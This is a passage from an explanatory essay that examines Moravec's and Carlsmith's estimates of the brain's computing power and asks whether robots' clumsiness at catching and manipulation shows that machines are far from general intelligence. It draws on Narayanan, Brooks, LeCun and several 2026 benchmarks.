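Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres lead from it to the rest of the brain. Each one signals differences in light within its own small patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Moravec put the rate at about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or movement at one point, so matching the retina would take

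1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup>

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. That gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The ratio of 100,000 is hard to reproduce. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only 30,000 times as large.

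He reached the same total with a different calculation in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), first published in 1999. Here he takes the retina to be two centimetres across and counts only the 0.1-millimetre-thick layer that processes the image. That layer weighs 0.02 grams, and the brain weighs 75,000 times as much. Leaving out the light-sensing cells is reasonable, since the rest of the brain has none, but it makes the ratio nearly eight times larger.

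Moravec could also have compared numbers of neurons. His 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million and the brain 100 billion.

| How to compare the brain with the retina | Ratio | Instructions per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Volume, with a retina 2 centimetres across and its full thickness | about 10,000 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Weight, counting only the image-processing layer | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
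| Volume, as stated in 1998 | 100,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> |

All four rows start from the same 1,000 MIPS, so the hundredfold spread comes entirely from the scaling. Moravec's own estimate also rose a hundredfold over time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he got 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second in the 1970s by counting switching events, 10<sup>13</sup> in the 1980s by scaling up the retina by neuron count, and 10<sup>14</sup> in the 1990s by scaling it up by volume. He switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

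Other researchers questioned whether the retina can stand in for the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, by Robin Hanson and others (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, highly optimized and fairly uniform, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He also preferred to scale by the number of neurons, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small, although his neuron counts imply that it is too large.

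Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He defended scaling by volume on the grounds that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should maximize computation per volume. He thought the resulting estimate could be too high, because the retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have forced evolution to pack more computation into it than into other tissue. It could also be too low, because the rest of the brain, free of that constraint, may have evolved better designs.

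He also checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. That is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. But this comparison adds little support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the estimate for the brain had been ten times lower, an efficiency of about a third might have seemed just as plausible.

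### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough review of such estimates is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He asks how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation.

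| Method | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s |
| Functional | A part of the brain that programs can imitate, scaled up | 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second in Moravec's case |
| Limit | The brain's energy use and the laws of physics | An upper bound, around 10<sup>22</sup> elementary operations per second |
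| Communication | How fast the brain moves information around | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, from the research group AI Impacts |

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. If each synapse receives a signal (a spike) between once every ten seconds and once a second, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for the effect of each spike, including any learning at the synapse, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs per second.

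Carlsmith gives less weight to the functional method, which Moravec used. Researchers don't know how much computing it would take to imitate everything the retina does, and the retina differs from the rest of the brain. For the visual cortex, they are also unsure what the tissue does. Some neural network models of retinal neurons suggest that Moravec's starting figure is too low, but Carlsmith considers them weak evidence.

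He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match a brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is required at under 10%. He adds that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Even if a given amount of computing is enough, a better program might need much less.

The best case for a very high estimate comes from a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses. They trained neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and the network needed seven layers to do this. Running it takes about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, whereas Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, the total would be 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

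Carlsmith considers the result suggestive but not strong evidence. A smaller network might do as well, and predicting a system's behavior is different from performing its function. Forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, even though the hurricane can't do the supercomputer's work. Moravec's figure is for programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and he said it was probably too low for simulating an actual neuron.

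### Instructions, operations and spikes

These estimates use three different units. An instruction is one step of a computer program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is always arithmetic. A spike arriving at a synapse is a physical event, and how many instructions or FLOPs it corresponds to depends on how much of its effect a program has to reproduce.

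Sandberg, for instance, estimated 10<sup>16</sup> spike events per second in the cortex and assumed that each would take one instruction, which gave him 10<sup>10</sup> MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's number. At Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100 FLOPs per spike, the same events would need 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Moravec didn't think counting spikes was useful, because a system's organization can greatly change how much useful computation it gets from each switching event.

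Sandberg also complained that MIPS ratings vary with the test program and processor design. Moravec replied that his benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two, which is minor beside the other uncertainties. A larger problem is that a chip's rated speed is a maximum, reached only if the data it needs arrives on time and the work divides into many pieces that it can do at the same time.

In 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on the Connection Machine CM-2, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 MIPS from the ordinary workstation on his desk.

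### A graphics card beside a brain

Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100, a graphics processor costing about $10,000, could perform roughly 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, that speed equals Moravec's estimate for the brain. It is a tenth of what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough and a thousandth of the top of his mechanistic range.

Shukla and colleagues used a newer card, an RTX 4090, for their catching robot. Nvidia rates the card at about 83 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and at several times more for less precise numbers. Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap computers powerful enough for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, and by his own measure he was about right on speed.

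Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. The card has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less. Carlsmith warns that no one can tell from FLOP/s alone whether a particular computer could match a brain, because the computer also needs enough memory and a fast enough connection to it.

Both estimates also leave out the computation needed for training. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-labelling network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPs to label one picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train. A computer fast enough to run a program with a person's abilities could therefore take far too long to train it. Moravec pointed out that trained programs do have one advantage over brains, because engineers can copy what one robot has learned to all the others.

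### Why a fast computer still drops the toy

Moravec argued in 1999 that if computing power is what robots lack, their abilities should catch up with those of animals and then people as computers get faster. It would count against his view if some skills remained out of reach even after robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain. A robot that has a card close to his threshold but catches fewer than four tosses in ten looks like such a case.

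But the misses can't show whether his number is too low, because catching doesn't take a whole human brain. Dogs catch Frisbees with much smaller ones. If the human brain is equivalent to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the workstation should have more than enough speed for catching. If the brain is equivalent to 10<sup>17</sup>, the card is about a thousand times too slow to match all of it but might still be fast enough for catching a toy. A better test would be to give the same robot a much faster computer, change nothing else, and see whether it catches more.

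Shukla and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the workstation and changing the software. One version used model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next movements from a model of the physics. In simulation, it caught 3.7% of underhand tosses, while a trained policy caught 79.5%. Both received the object's exact position.

The scoring formula also affected how well the policy worked under different physics. When the team mainly rewarded the policy for bringing its palm close to the object, it caught 73.8% of underhand tosses in the simulator where it had trained but only 16.2% in another simulator. When they changed that part of the formula to reward bringing all its fingertips close, it caught 81.6% in the second simulator, five times as many. More computing might also help by allowing a larger network or longer training, but the first limit the team ran into was clearly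 software.

How much the sensors matter depends on the robot. In simulation, noisy camera readings made the toy-catching policy miss many catches. They mattered less for the humanoid that traps boxes against its chest, for which Jia and colleagues report success rates of 85.7% with simulated vision and 87.9% with privileged information. The physical box-catcher still did worse than people, probably in large part because the real world, including the robot's own body, differs from the simulator.

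Operations per second also don't measure the delay between camera and motors, and no computer can strengthen the toy-catching robot's weak wrist joints.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has a much simpler nervous system, gives clearer evidence that computing speed isn't enough. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per neuron, imitating them would take about 300,000 instructions per second. Even at the very high rate from the Beniaguev experiment, it would take 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, well within the rated speed of one graphics card. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers don't know enough about what the neurons do, and Carlsmith didn't think computing power was the main obstacle.

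Hanson had made a similar point about AI in 1998. Moravec had cited chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition as examples of progress that followed computer speed. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computer speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster computers gave no particular reason to expect progress on those. Moravec answered that intuition needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and that lack of speed was holding AI back at the time. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had far more computing power.

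Misses by the ball-catching robot are weak evidence that Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is too low, because the robot's software, sensors and arm seem to account for many of them. The misses are also weak evidence of how far machines are from matching the brain's computing power.

### Twenty watts

A human brain produces everything people do on about 20 watts. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts, so at full load the card alone uses more than 20 times as much power. This comparison requires no conversion between spikes and FLOPs.

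How much more efficient the brain is per operation again depends on the uncertain estimate of its computing power. The card performs about 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s per watt. If the brain's work is equivalent to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s per watt and is about 270 times as efficient as the card. It would be less than three times as efficient at the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and about 27,000 times as efficient at the top.

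The 20 watts can also provide an upper bound, which is the idea behind Carlsmith's limit method. According to a physical law called Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least

kT ln 2

joules of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this is 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so 20 watts could pay for at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second. Carlsmith quotes a figure from Sandberg that is more than twice as high because it uses a smaller energy per erasure. For a bound this loose, the difference hardly matters.

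The brain almost certainly does far less computing than the bound allows. Carlsmith cites an estimate from 1998 that synapses and cells use 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the physical minimum of energy. Much of the brain's energy also goes to upkeep. In the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, neurons use about 28% of the energy to maintain their resting voltage.

Low power use matters most for a robot that has to carry its own computer and battery. A card running at 450 watts would drain a battery more than 20 times as fast as one running at 20 watts, the power a brain uses. But the seated robot's program ran on a workstation, so its computer's power use doesn't explain why it dropped the toys.

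## What a lag in perception and movement says about general intelligence

A robot with a fast enough computer may still drop a toy because of poor software or a weak wrist. People who take the dropped toy as a sign of how far machines are from human intelligence usually rely on an argument about evolution. It has four steps:

1. Perception and movement have been evolving for far longer than abstract reasoning.
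2. They are therefore the harder part of intelligence.
3. Machines are worse at them than people are, and even worse than children.
4. Machines are therefore far from human-level general intelligence, meaning ability equal to a person's across a wide range of tasks.

Steps 1 and 3 are claims of fact, while steps 2 and 4 are inferences that could fail even if the facts are right.

### What evolutionary age predicts

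Moravec made the first two steps in *Mind Children*. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He thought reasoning only seems especially difficult because people have not yet mastered it.

The first step is well supported, even though a billion years is a high estimate. Animals have had eyes for only a little over half a billion years, but that still makes seeing thousands of times older than abstract thought, by Moravec's dating.

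The second step is weaker, because a skill's age indicates how long natural selection has had to improve it, not how hard it is to build a machine that has it. For example, telling light from dark is one of the oldest abilities animals have, yet a sensor costing a few cents can do it.

The evolutionary age of a physical skill also poorly predicts how hard it is to build into a machine. Engineers have had more trouble with hands than with sight or walking, but hands should have been the easiest of the three if older skills were harder to build. Animals could see before they walked on land, and they walked on land for hundreds of millions of years before primates had grasping hands. In *Marketing's Paradox*, a column from the robotics trade association A3, the roboticist Ken Goldberg says that humanoids now move around very well but that their dexterity is still far behind. Three skills are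 too few to establish a rule, and walking isn't fully solved either. Fortune (2025) reported from a conference that many robots still struggle to climb stairs, although some can do backflips.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) proposes measuring the effect of evolution on a skill by how much people differ in it. They should differ little in skills that natural selection has had a long time to perfect, and more in newer ones. By this measure, recognizing friends and family appears to be an old skill, since nearly everyone does it well. One-handed catching appears to be newer, since people's success rates in the ball-machine experiment described earlier ranged from 2% to 85%. This is only a rough guide, because how much people differ also depends on how hard the test is. Still, the range suggests that catching a small, fast ball is largely a sporting skill, even if reaching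 for moving things is ancient.

Moravec also wrote that reasoning works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. If so, reasoning also depends on the billion years of evolution behind perception and movement, and its age can't be separated from theirs.

### Narayanan's four kinds of task

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this objection in the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, which his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published on 29 January 2026. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the rest.

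His main complaint is that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and check whether the two run in opposite directions. The result would depend on which tasks went into the sample. Narayanan sorts them into four kinds:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
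| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

According to Narayanan, AI researchers mostly pay attention to two of these kinds of task. Soccer interests them because human players prove it can be done, and web search because it is useful. They ignore tic-tac-toe because it is trivial, and hit songs because nobody makes progress on them.

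Leaving out two of the four kinds of task can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each kind. Of the 200 tasks that are easy for people, 100 are easy for machines and 100 are hard, so knowing that a task is easy for people doesn't help predict whether it is easy for machines. If researchers then overlook the tasks that are easy for both and those that are hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and the paradox seems to hold without exception.

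This explains how people could believe in the paradox even if it were false, but it doesn't show that the paradox is false. Nobody knows how many tasks of each kind there are, or even how to count them, since measuring brightness could count as one task or a thousand.

Several readers objected in the comments on AI as Normal Technology. One argued that Moravec's claim was never meant to cover every task, and was only about the irony that a simple computer can play chess while filling a dishwasher is hard for it. That is a fair reading of Moravec, but a few ironic examples can't support a forecast about general intelligence. Another reader complained that Narayanan uses "hard" both for things that are difficult to learn and for things that just take a long time. Searching the web is easy for anyone who can read, so it may be in the wrong row.

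### Two partial tests

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare difficulty for people and for machines across many tasks, though neither takes a fair sample of everything people do.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents, programs that operate a computer by themselves, on tasks rated by how long a person would probably need. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of those that would take 30 minutes to two hours and 44.4% of shorter ones. If the paradox held in general, the share of hard tasks would fall as tasks got longer. But only 11.1% of the shortest tasks were easy for the agents, which the paper attributes to the demands of perceiving the screen and interacting with it.

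*CogToM* (January 2026) tests how well language models understand people's minds. For most types of question, the models' accuracy was similar to how often two human experts agreed on the answer. The largest exception was a group of questions about perception, on which the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%. Expert agreement is an imperfect measure of how easy a question is, and newer models may do better.

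In both tests, tasks that are harder for people are mostly harder for machines too, with an exception where perception is involved. This exception is much smaller than the paradox Moravec described. But both tests use screens or text, where machines are strongest, so including tasks like folding laundry or catching balls would probably make the exception larger.

### Vision left the list

Seeing used to be a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines. Narayanan points out that people stopped citing it after about 2012 or 2013, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) sharply improved how well programs recognize objects. Most of the ideas behind deep learning existed before Moravec published his book, but researchers only later began running the networks on graphics processors.

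In 2010, someone relying on the evolutionary argument would have expected vision to remain hard for a long time. The breakthrough better fits Moravec's other explanation, that computers were too slow for perception.

Step 3 is therefore false for face recognition, at least in its usual form, because programs now match photographs of strangers better than most adults do. One of Narayanan's readers insists that AI is still much worse at perception than a one-year-old. This can also be true, because perception involves more than naming what is in a picture. A one-year-old also uses her eyes to crawl around a chair and pick up a spoon.

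### Reasoning is hard too

The second step holds only if reasoning is the easy part. Narayanan says that this is true only in closed domains, where the rules are complete and known in advance. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s system that could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs fail quickly on real problems, which require common sense, and common sense is itself on the usual list of things that are hard for machines.

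Narayanan suggests that feedback may explain the difference. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately. A program can also write millions of legal arguments, but there is no immediate and accurate way to determine which ones are good.

If Narayanan is right, machines may still be far from human level, but the reason would be their performance in law and science rather than their difficulty catching balls. He regards superhuman AI reasoning as a myth. His critique removes the evolutionary argument's support for its conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is wrong.

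### Brooks on hands

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) makes the strongest case that the physical lag is real and will last. He relies mainly on the history of robotics and says little about evolution. In 1961, Heinrich Ernst got a computer-controlled arm at MIT to pick up and stack blocks. The most common robot hand today is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none strong and durable enough for industry. Videos show such hands doing one task well, but Brooks says the skill doesn't carry over to other tasks.

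Many companies hope to solve this by training neural networks on large amounts of data, as others have done for speech, pictures and text. Brooks replies that those successes depended on engineers using knowledge of human senses to prepare the data. Speech recognition programs, for instance, typically cut the sound into frames about 25 milliseconds long and split each frame into frequency bands before any learning starts. These steps came from telephone engineers who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs.

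Humanoid companies, by contrast, mostly train their robots on video of people's hands. Video shows how fingers move, but not how hard they press or what they feel. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, summarizes him as saying that investors in humanoids are wasting their money. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they don't have legs.

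His essay cites the "Robot Olympics" that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed, a set of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried many of them, and its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average (*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, 2025). The robots opened a self-closing door and went through it, used a key, and washed a greasy pan. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with simple grippers and vision alone.

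The figures are the company's own, but they are evidence against Brooks's claim that robots can't learn such tasks without touch. They are much weaker evidence against his claim about generality, because the company trained its model further on each task. For most tasks it used up to about nine hours of new data, whereas an eight-year-old who can dress herself doesn't need eight hours of practice to turn a sock inside out.

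### LeCun on what a child sees

Yann LeCun gives a different reason to take perception seriously. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His estimate of a young child's visual input, about 17 million bytes per second, helps explain why. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, at six bytes per word, takes in 25 bytes of text per second, so vision supplies about 700,000 times as much data as the text does.

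A reader of AI as Normal Technology makes a similar point about how much data it takes to describe an object. Four bits are enough to record what stands on each of a chessboard's 64 squares, so the whole position fits into 32 bytes, whereas no practical amount of data would completely describe a flower.

Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, however, because much of what the eyes receive is repetition. People who are blind from birth receive no visual input and still develop full human intelligence, so hearing and touch must be able to teach most of what a child learns by seeing.

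The argument still stands in a weaker form, in which a mind needs some direct experience of the physical world that text can't replace. Quanta Magazine mentions LeCun among the researchers excited about world models, programs that learn to predict how a scene will change. If he is right, a machine that lacks this knowledge will also reason badly about anything physical, and its clumsiness will be a symptom of that wider problem. This is the best available support for step 4, but it works only if the machine is clumsy because it doesn't understand the world, and a robot can be clumsy for several other reasons.

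### Four explanations for clumsy robots

Robotics companies prefer to explain the lag by a lack of data. Physical Intelligence describes Moravec's paradox as a problem of scarce data. Programmers could write down the rules of chess, but nobody can write down how to hold a slippery pan. A robot has to learn that from examples, and the web contains few useful ones. When the company gave the same tasks to a standard vision and language model without its earlier training on robots, the model failed at all of them. Goldberg estimates that large language models are trained on 100,000 years' worth of data and says robots have nothing close to that. Ten thousand robots recording day and night would need ten years to collect as much.

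More of the same data may not be enough. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force. A shortage of examples also doesn't explain every failure. The toy-catching robot had plenty of practice, though only with simulated contact, and still missed or dropped most real tosses.

Morgan and colleagues, who designed AthenaZero, emphasize hardware. They write that software for robot arms has advanced rapidly while most laboratories still use arms designed decades ago. A heavy arm knocks a light object away before the hand can close. A controller can make the arm behave as if it were lighter by sensing force and giving way, but according to research they cite, this can reduce the motors' apparent inertia by a factor of at most about four to six.

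The history of walking robots supports them. Sangbae Kim, who developed the motors that many legged robots now use, told Quanta Magazine that researchers had tried reinforcement learning on robots before, but that robots with conventional motors broke whenever something went wrong. Hardware was also the obstacle in two of the Robot Olympics tasks. One gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

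But good hardware hasn't been enough either. Morgan and colleagues measured the effective mass of the Barrett WAM, a commercial arm, and found it close to AthenaZero's, yet the WAM has not given robots general dexterity. They say handling objects in general requires control, sensing and cognition together, and that their robot addresses only the first two.

Narayanan attributes much of the pattern to investment, since he thinks the paradox reflects what researchers have found worth working on. This was more plausible when few people were paying for robots. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, writes that robots can't match even a toddler's dexterity despite unprecedented commercial investment. But that investment is recent, and deep learning took decades to get from its main ideas to its breakthrough in vision. The investment explanation is compatible with the others, because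 money can only help by paying for data, hardware or better programs.

The remaining explanation is a lack of intelligence, which the four-step argument depends on. For catching, it is the least convincing of the four explanations, because a catch takes about half a second and requires neither a long plan nor memory of anything hidden. To clear up an unfamiliar kitchen, by contrast, a robot has to work out where things belong, remember what it has already done and change its plan when a cupboard is full.

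### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers change one thing and leave the rest alone:

| Explanation | What to change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Add recordings of real contact, including force | Success keeps rising |
| Hardware | Run an equally well-tuned program on a lighter arm or a better hand | Success rises on the new hardware |
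| Intelligence | Keep the movements the same but add more to remember or plan | Success falls as the mental load grows |
| Investment | Compare similar skills that have received different amounts of money | The better-funded skills are ahead |

Researchers could run the first three experiments now. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, is designed for the third experiment. One group of its tasks increases what the robot must remember, such as hidden hazards or pairs of cards, but requires only routine movements. A second group makes the movements harder, with heavier loads or more dominoes, for example, and a third group combines both. Each task has three levels of difficulty with the same goal. A robot whose score drops only in the first group has a memory or reasoning problem that a better hand wouldn't fix.

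Another way to test a robot's hardware is to have a person control it. In *RoboWits* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that call for creative problem solving, people operated a simulated robot by remote control and solved all 60 of the tasks they tried, with two minutes per attempt. If a robot fails those tasks with the same simulated body, the body can't be the reason. The test works because the tasks are slow. In the remote-control catching trial described earlier, delay in the controls interfered with the test.

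The investment comparison is the hardest to make because nobody knows which skills are equally difficult. Funders also choose projects they expect to succeed, so well-funded skills might be ahead even if the money had no effect.

No robot appears to have taken all four tests on a single skill. Until one has, researchers can't attribute a poor catching score to a lack of intelligence.

### One scale or several

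Machine results from 2026 are hard to place on the single scale that the phrase "far from human level" implies. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when that tier first appeared in July 2025, with a slightly different set of problems. The toy-catching humanoid, meanwhile, caught 27 of 72 tosses.

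GPT-6 Astra and the catching program are different systems. GPT-6 Astra has no arm, and the catching program can't read a question. The contrast shows that engineers can build mathematical ability and catching ability separately, not that a system good at mathematics is bad at catching.

To rank such systems on one scale, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Suppose a ten-year-old solves none of the mathematics problems and catches 60% of the same tosses. (The 60% is invented, since nobody has run that test.) Let w be the weight given to mathematics and 1 − w the weight given to catching. The model then scores 97.6w and the child 60(1 − w). The two are equal when

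w = 60 / (97.6 + 60) = 0.38

The model is ahead of the child if mathematics counts for more than 38% of the total and behind if it counts for less, but the experiments don't establish how much it should count.

A single scale is more useful for people than for machines because people's abilities tend to be correlated. As the 1961 calculus program showed, a machine's score on one test is much weaker evidence about its other abilities. This applies to low scores as much as to high ones, so we can't infer from 97.6% in mathematics that a machine can catch, or from 38% at catching that it can't do mathematics.

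An engineer could also connect the two programs so that one answers written questions and the other catches thrown toys. The combined machine would match both programs' scores but couldn't do anything new. Whether this brings it closer to a person depends on whether general intelligence means having many skills or being able to use what one has learned in new situations. LeCun and Brooks are both mainly concerned with the second.

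General intelligence can exist without the ability to catch, and vice versa. Someone who is paralysed from the neck down can't catch, but is no less intelligent for it. Dogs can catch frisbees without having anything like human-level intelligence. A defender of step 4 could answer that a paralysed person's brain might still be able to control a working arm, so the person lacks only the performance, not the competence. But the same defence could be made for a robot with a weak wrist.

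### Definitions with and without a body

Some definitions of human-level intelligence leave out physical skill on purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. Its definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047.

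Under this definition, a robot's catching score is irrelevant, so AGI could arrive while every humanoid robot still drops most of the toys people throw to it. Slow progress with robot hands can't explain the panel's long forecasts either, unless the panel thinks office work depends on the abilities those robots lack.

Other definitions of general intelligence include physical ability. Economists who study the effects of AI on work sometimes consider machines that can perform every task more efficiently than people, including the work of plumbers and nurses as well as accountants. Brooks quotes an even more literal version from Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 that a sure way to build a thinking machine would be to take a whole man and replace his parts one by one with machinery. Turing thought this was too difficult with the technology of his day. Because both standards require dexterity, we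 can conclude that today's robots are far from meeting them without any argument about evolution.

Both kinds of definition include face recognition, since comparing photographs is desk work. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard would require a program to beat the top tenth of forensic face examiners. In the 2025 comparison described earlier, some people still scored higher than the neural network.
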